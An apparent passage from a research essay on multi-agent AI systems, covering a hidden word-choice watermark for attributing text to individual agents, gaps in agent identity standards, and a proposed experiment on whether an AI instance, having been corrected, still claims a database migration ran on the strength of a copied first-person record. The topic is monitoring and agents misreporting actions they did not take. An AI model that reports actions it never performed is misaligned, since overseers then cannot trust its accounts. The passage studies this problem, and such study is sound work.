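If the labels are gone, some may be recoverable from the text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly and secretly biases each agent's choice of words, so that someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the words and word pieces correctly. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy fell to between 21.51 and 24.45 percent, against 0 to 4.17 percent for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would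 be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so the method's lower scores would be close to chance if the measure required only naming the right agent, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that it required more.

This method identifies the writer of a text, who may not be the one who acted. In the fork, the copied sentences would still have A's bias, which would help show that A wrote them. In the merge, a model that did none of the work compacted the file, and the summary would have that model's bias.

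The shop's harness can give every instance a name because one company runs them all. If a contractor's agents also write to the file, B depends on names that another company has assigned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that must be filled for controls on such systems to work.

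### Correcting an agent without informing it

An experimenter could extend the test with the practice database to find out what an instance still believes after it gives up "I ran it". Instance A runs migration 0042, and the experimenter gives B one of four records: the sentence "I ran migration 0042", the tool's output, both, or a summary with the row count and no names. B first reports how the migration went. The experimenter then tells B, "You sent the database no commands today", and asks whether anyone ran the migration, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as the possible answers.

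Other instances should receive the correction and the question without any record. This applies the condition that Smith and McGlynn discuss. If 15 percent of these instances answer "yes", and 80 percent of the instances with a bare first-person sentence do, the sentence accounts for about 65 percentage points of the 80.

In half of the runs, B should learn beforehand that its harness sometimes copies contexts. If only these instances keep the fallback when they have just the bare sentence, then the sentence doesn't support the fallback without knowledge of the harness, and the result would fit Morgan's view well. If the other instances keep it too, they may be treating the sentence as testimony, or they may have learned in training that agents share records. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these two explanations. If nearly all instances keep the fallback when they have the tool's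 output, but few do with the sentence alone, the form of the record makes the difference.

An instance that answers "yes" might still be guessing, so the experimenter also needs runs in which nobody completed the migration, either because it ran only in test mode or because a time limit stopped it. B should get the records these runs leave behind. If B answers "yes" just as often in these runs, its record doesn't help it tell whether anyone completed the migration. Four records, two levels of warning and two outcomes make 16 combinations. At 100 runs each, that is 1,600 runs per model, plus 200 in which B gets no record, half of them with the warning.

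Finally, the experimenter should give B access to the database, ask it to make sure the migration is in place, and note whether it checks first or simply runs the command again.
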